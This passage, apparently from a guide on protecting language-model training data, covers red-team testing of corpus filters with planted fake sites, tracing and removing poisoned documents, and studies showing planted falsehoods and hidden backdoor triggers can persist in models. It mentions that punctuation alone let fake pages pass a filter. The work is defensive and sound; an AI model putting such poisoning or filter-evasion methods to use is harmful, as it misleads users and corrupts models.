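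The evidence is mixed on how much this knowledge helps. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, and found no significant increase in survival. But when Zhang and colleagues controlled an entire page, punctuation alone determined whether most copies passed the FineWeb pipeline. One likely reason for the difference is that a comment is only a small part of a page, so rewording it hardly affects the page's score. The owner of a fake site controls the whole page, so the second result is more relevant to impersonation.

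The builder should decide in advance how many attempts testers get, because with enough attempts somebody will probably get a fake through by chance. The report should give both the share of attempts that succeeded and the best result, and compare them with the first round. If a much larger share of fakes gets through, the pipeline was relying on impersonators not knowing its rules.

The people who repair the filters shouldn't see all the planted fakes. If they tune a filter until it catches all 300, repeating the test won't show whether it can catch others. Keeping a third of the fakes secret leaves some that can test the repair. The honest sites also have to go through the pipeline again, since a stricter filter may remove more of them.

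The tester can also put the same fakes into a closed copy of the search index and record whether the system retrieves each one, cites it and repeats its claim, as in the planted-page tests of search agents.

### When a fake turns up late

Some fakes will get through even a well-tested pipeline. Suppose the Courier reports the clone after a model has been trained on the clone's articles. Before deleting anything, the builder should save the page and its records as evidence and send the address to whoever maintains the blocklist. They should then remove the clone from the search index before dealing with the training data, because an indexed page can affect answers immediately.

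The builder then uses provenance records to find the other copies, because a search for identical text can miss some. Zhang and colleagues found 14 captures of Poison Fountain's feed in Common Crawl, all different, so they had to use the crawl records to trace them. In a pipeline that rewrites pages, each rewritten document needs the identifier of its source. Otherwise, the builder may delete the clone's article but leave its paraphrase in the corpus.

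Once the builder has removed the false documents and restored the genuine copies they displaced, the corrected corpus needs a new version number. People who downloaded an open corpus will still have the old version, so its builder should also publish the identifiers of the deleted documents. The builder can then use the clone as a plant in the next test.

The trained model is harder to repair. The builder should first test whether it repeats the claim by asking both open and direct questions and comparing its answers with those of a model that never saw the clone. If a single article had no measurable effect, it is reasonable to record the article and leave the model alone. If the model repeats the claim, the builder has several repair options.

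A false claim may persist after more training on clean text. Tian and Rizoiu taught a model the wrong capitals for some countries, then trained it further on text that didn't mention those countries. Afterward it gave the false capital on 146 of 165 test prompts, up from 121. By contrast, Souly and colleagues found that clean training slowly weakened a hidden trigger.

**Training on the correct facts** can restore a model's direct answers without repairing everything that depends on those facts. Tian and Rizoiu also had their models answer yes-or-no questions in a game, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick a capital from eight cities. In one experiment, false capitals had replaced the true ones in the training text. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but the rule picked it only 10.8% of the time, slightly less often than chance.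 The rule picked it 88.4% of the time for models that had received the same extra training but had never learned the falsehoods.

Correction worked better when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, as they would in most web corpora, and accuracy in the game was then 82.7% after correction. Both experiments used a single model, so they are a reason to test a model's decisions after a correction, but they don't prove that corrections usually fail.

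**Unlearning** methods try to remove the influence of particular documents without retraining the model. Yoon and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation in which existing methods often failed to remove the effects of poisoned data. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) reports more success in a narrow case, where a summarisation model is trained to become worse at reproducing about 1,000 identified bad examples. This takes 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor, with little loss of quality on clean text. The method may be worth trying after fine-tuning on a small dataset, but the result is much weaker evidence that unlearning can remove the influence of one story in a pretraining corpus.

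The builder could retrain from a saved version of the model that predates the first false document, but this usually saves little compared with starting over. If the bridge story appeared seven times at random points in training, its first appearance would come, on average, an eighth of the way through, so the builder would still have to repeat seven-eighths of the run. With 250 false documents, the builder would have to repeat almost all of it.

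For one false story, it is usually more sensible to give the model correct sources when it answers and leave the clone out of the next training run. A hidden trigger is different because the builder can't test for it without knowing what it is. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never produced the harmful command without the trigger. If the builder finds in the records that hundreds of related fakes reached training and their purpose is unclear, good test results are not enough to clear the model. The builder then has to decide from the number and content of the documents whether to restrict what the model can do or retrain it.
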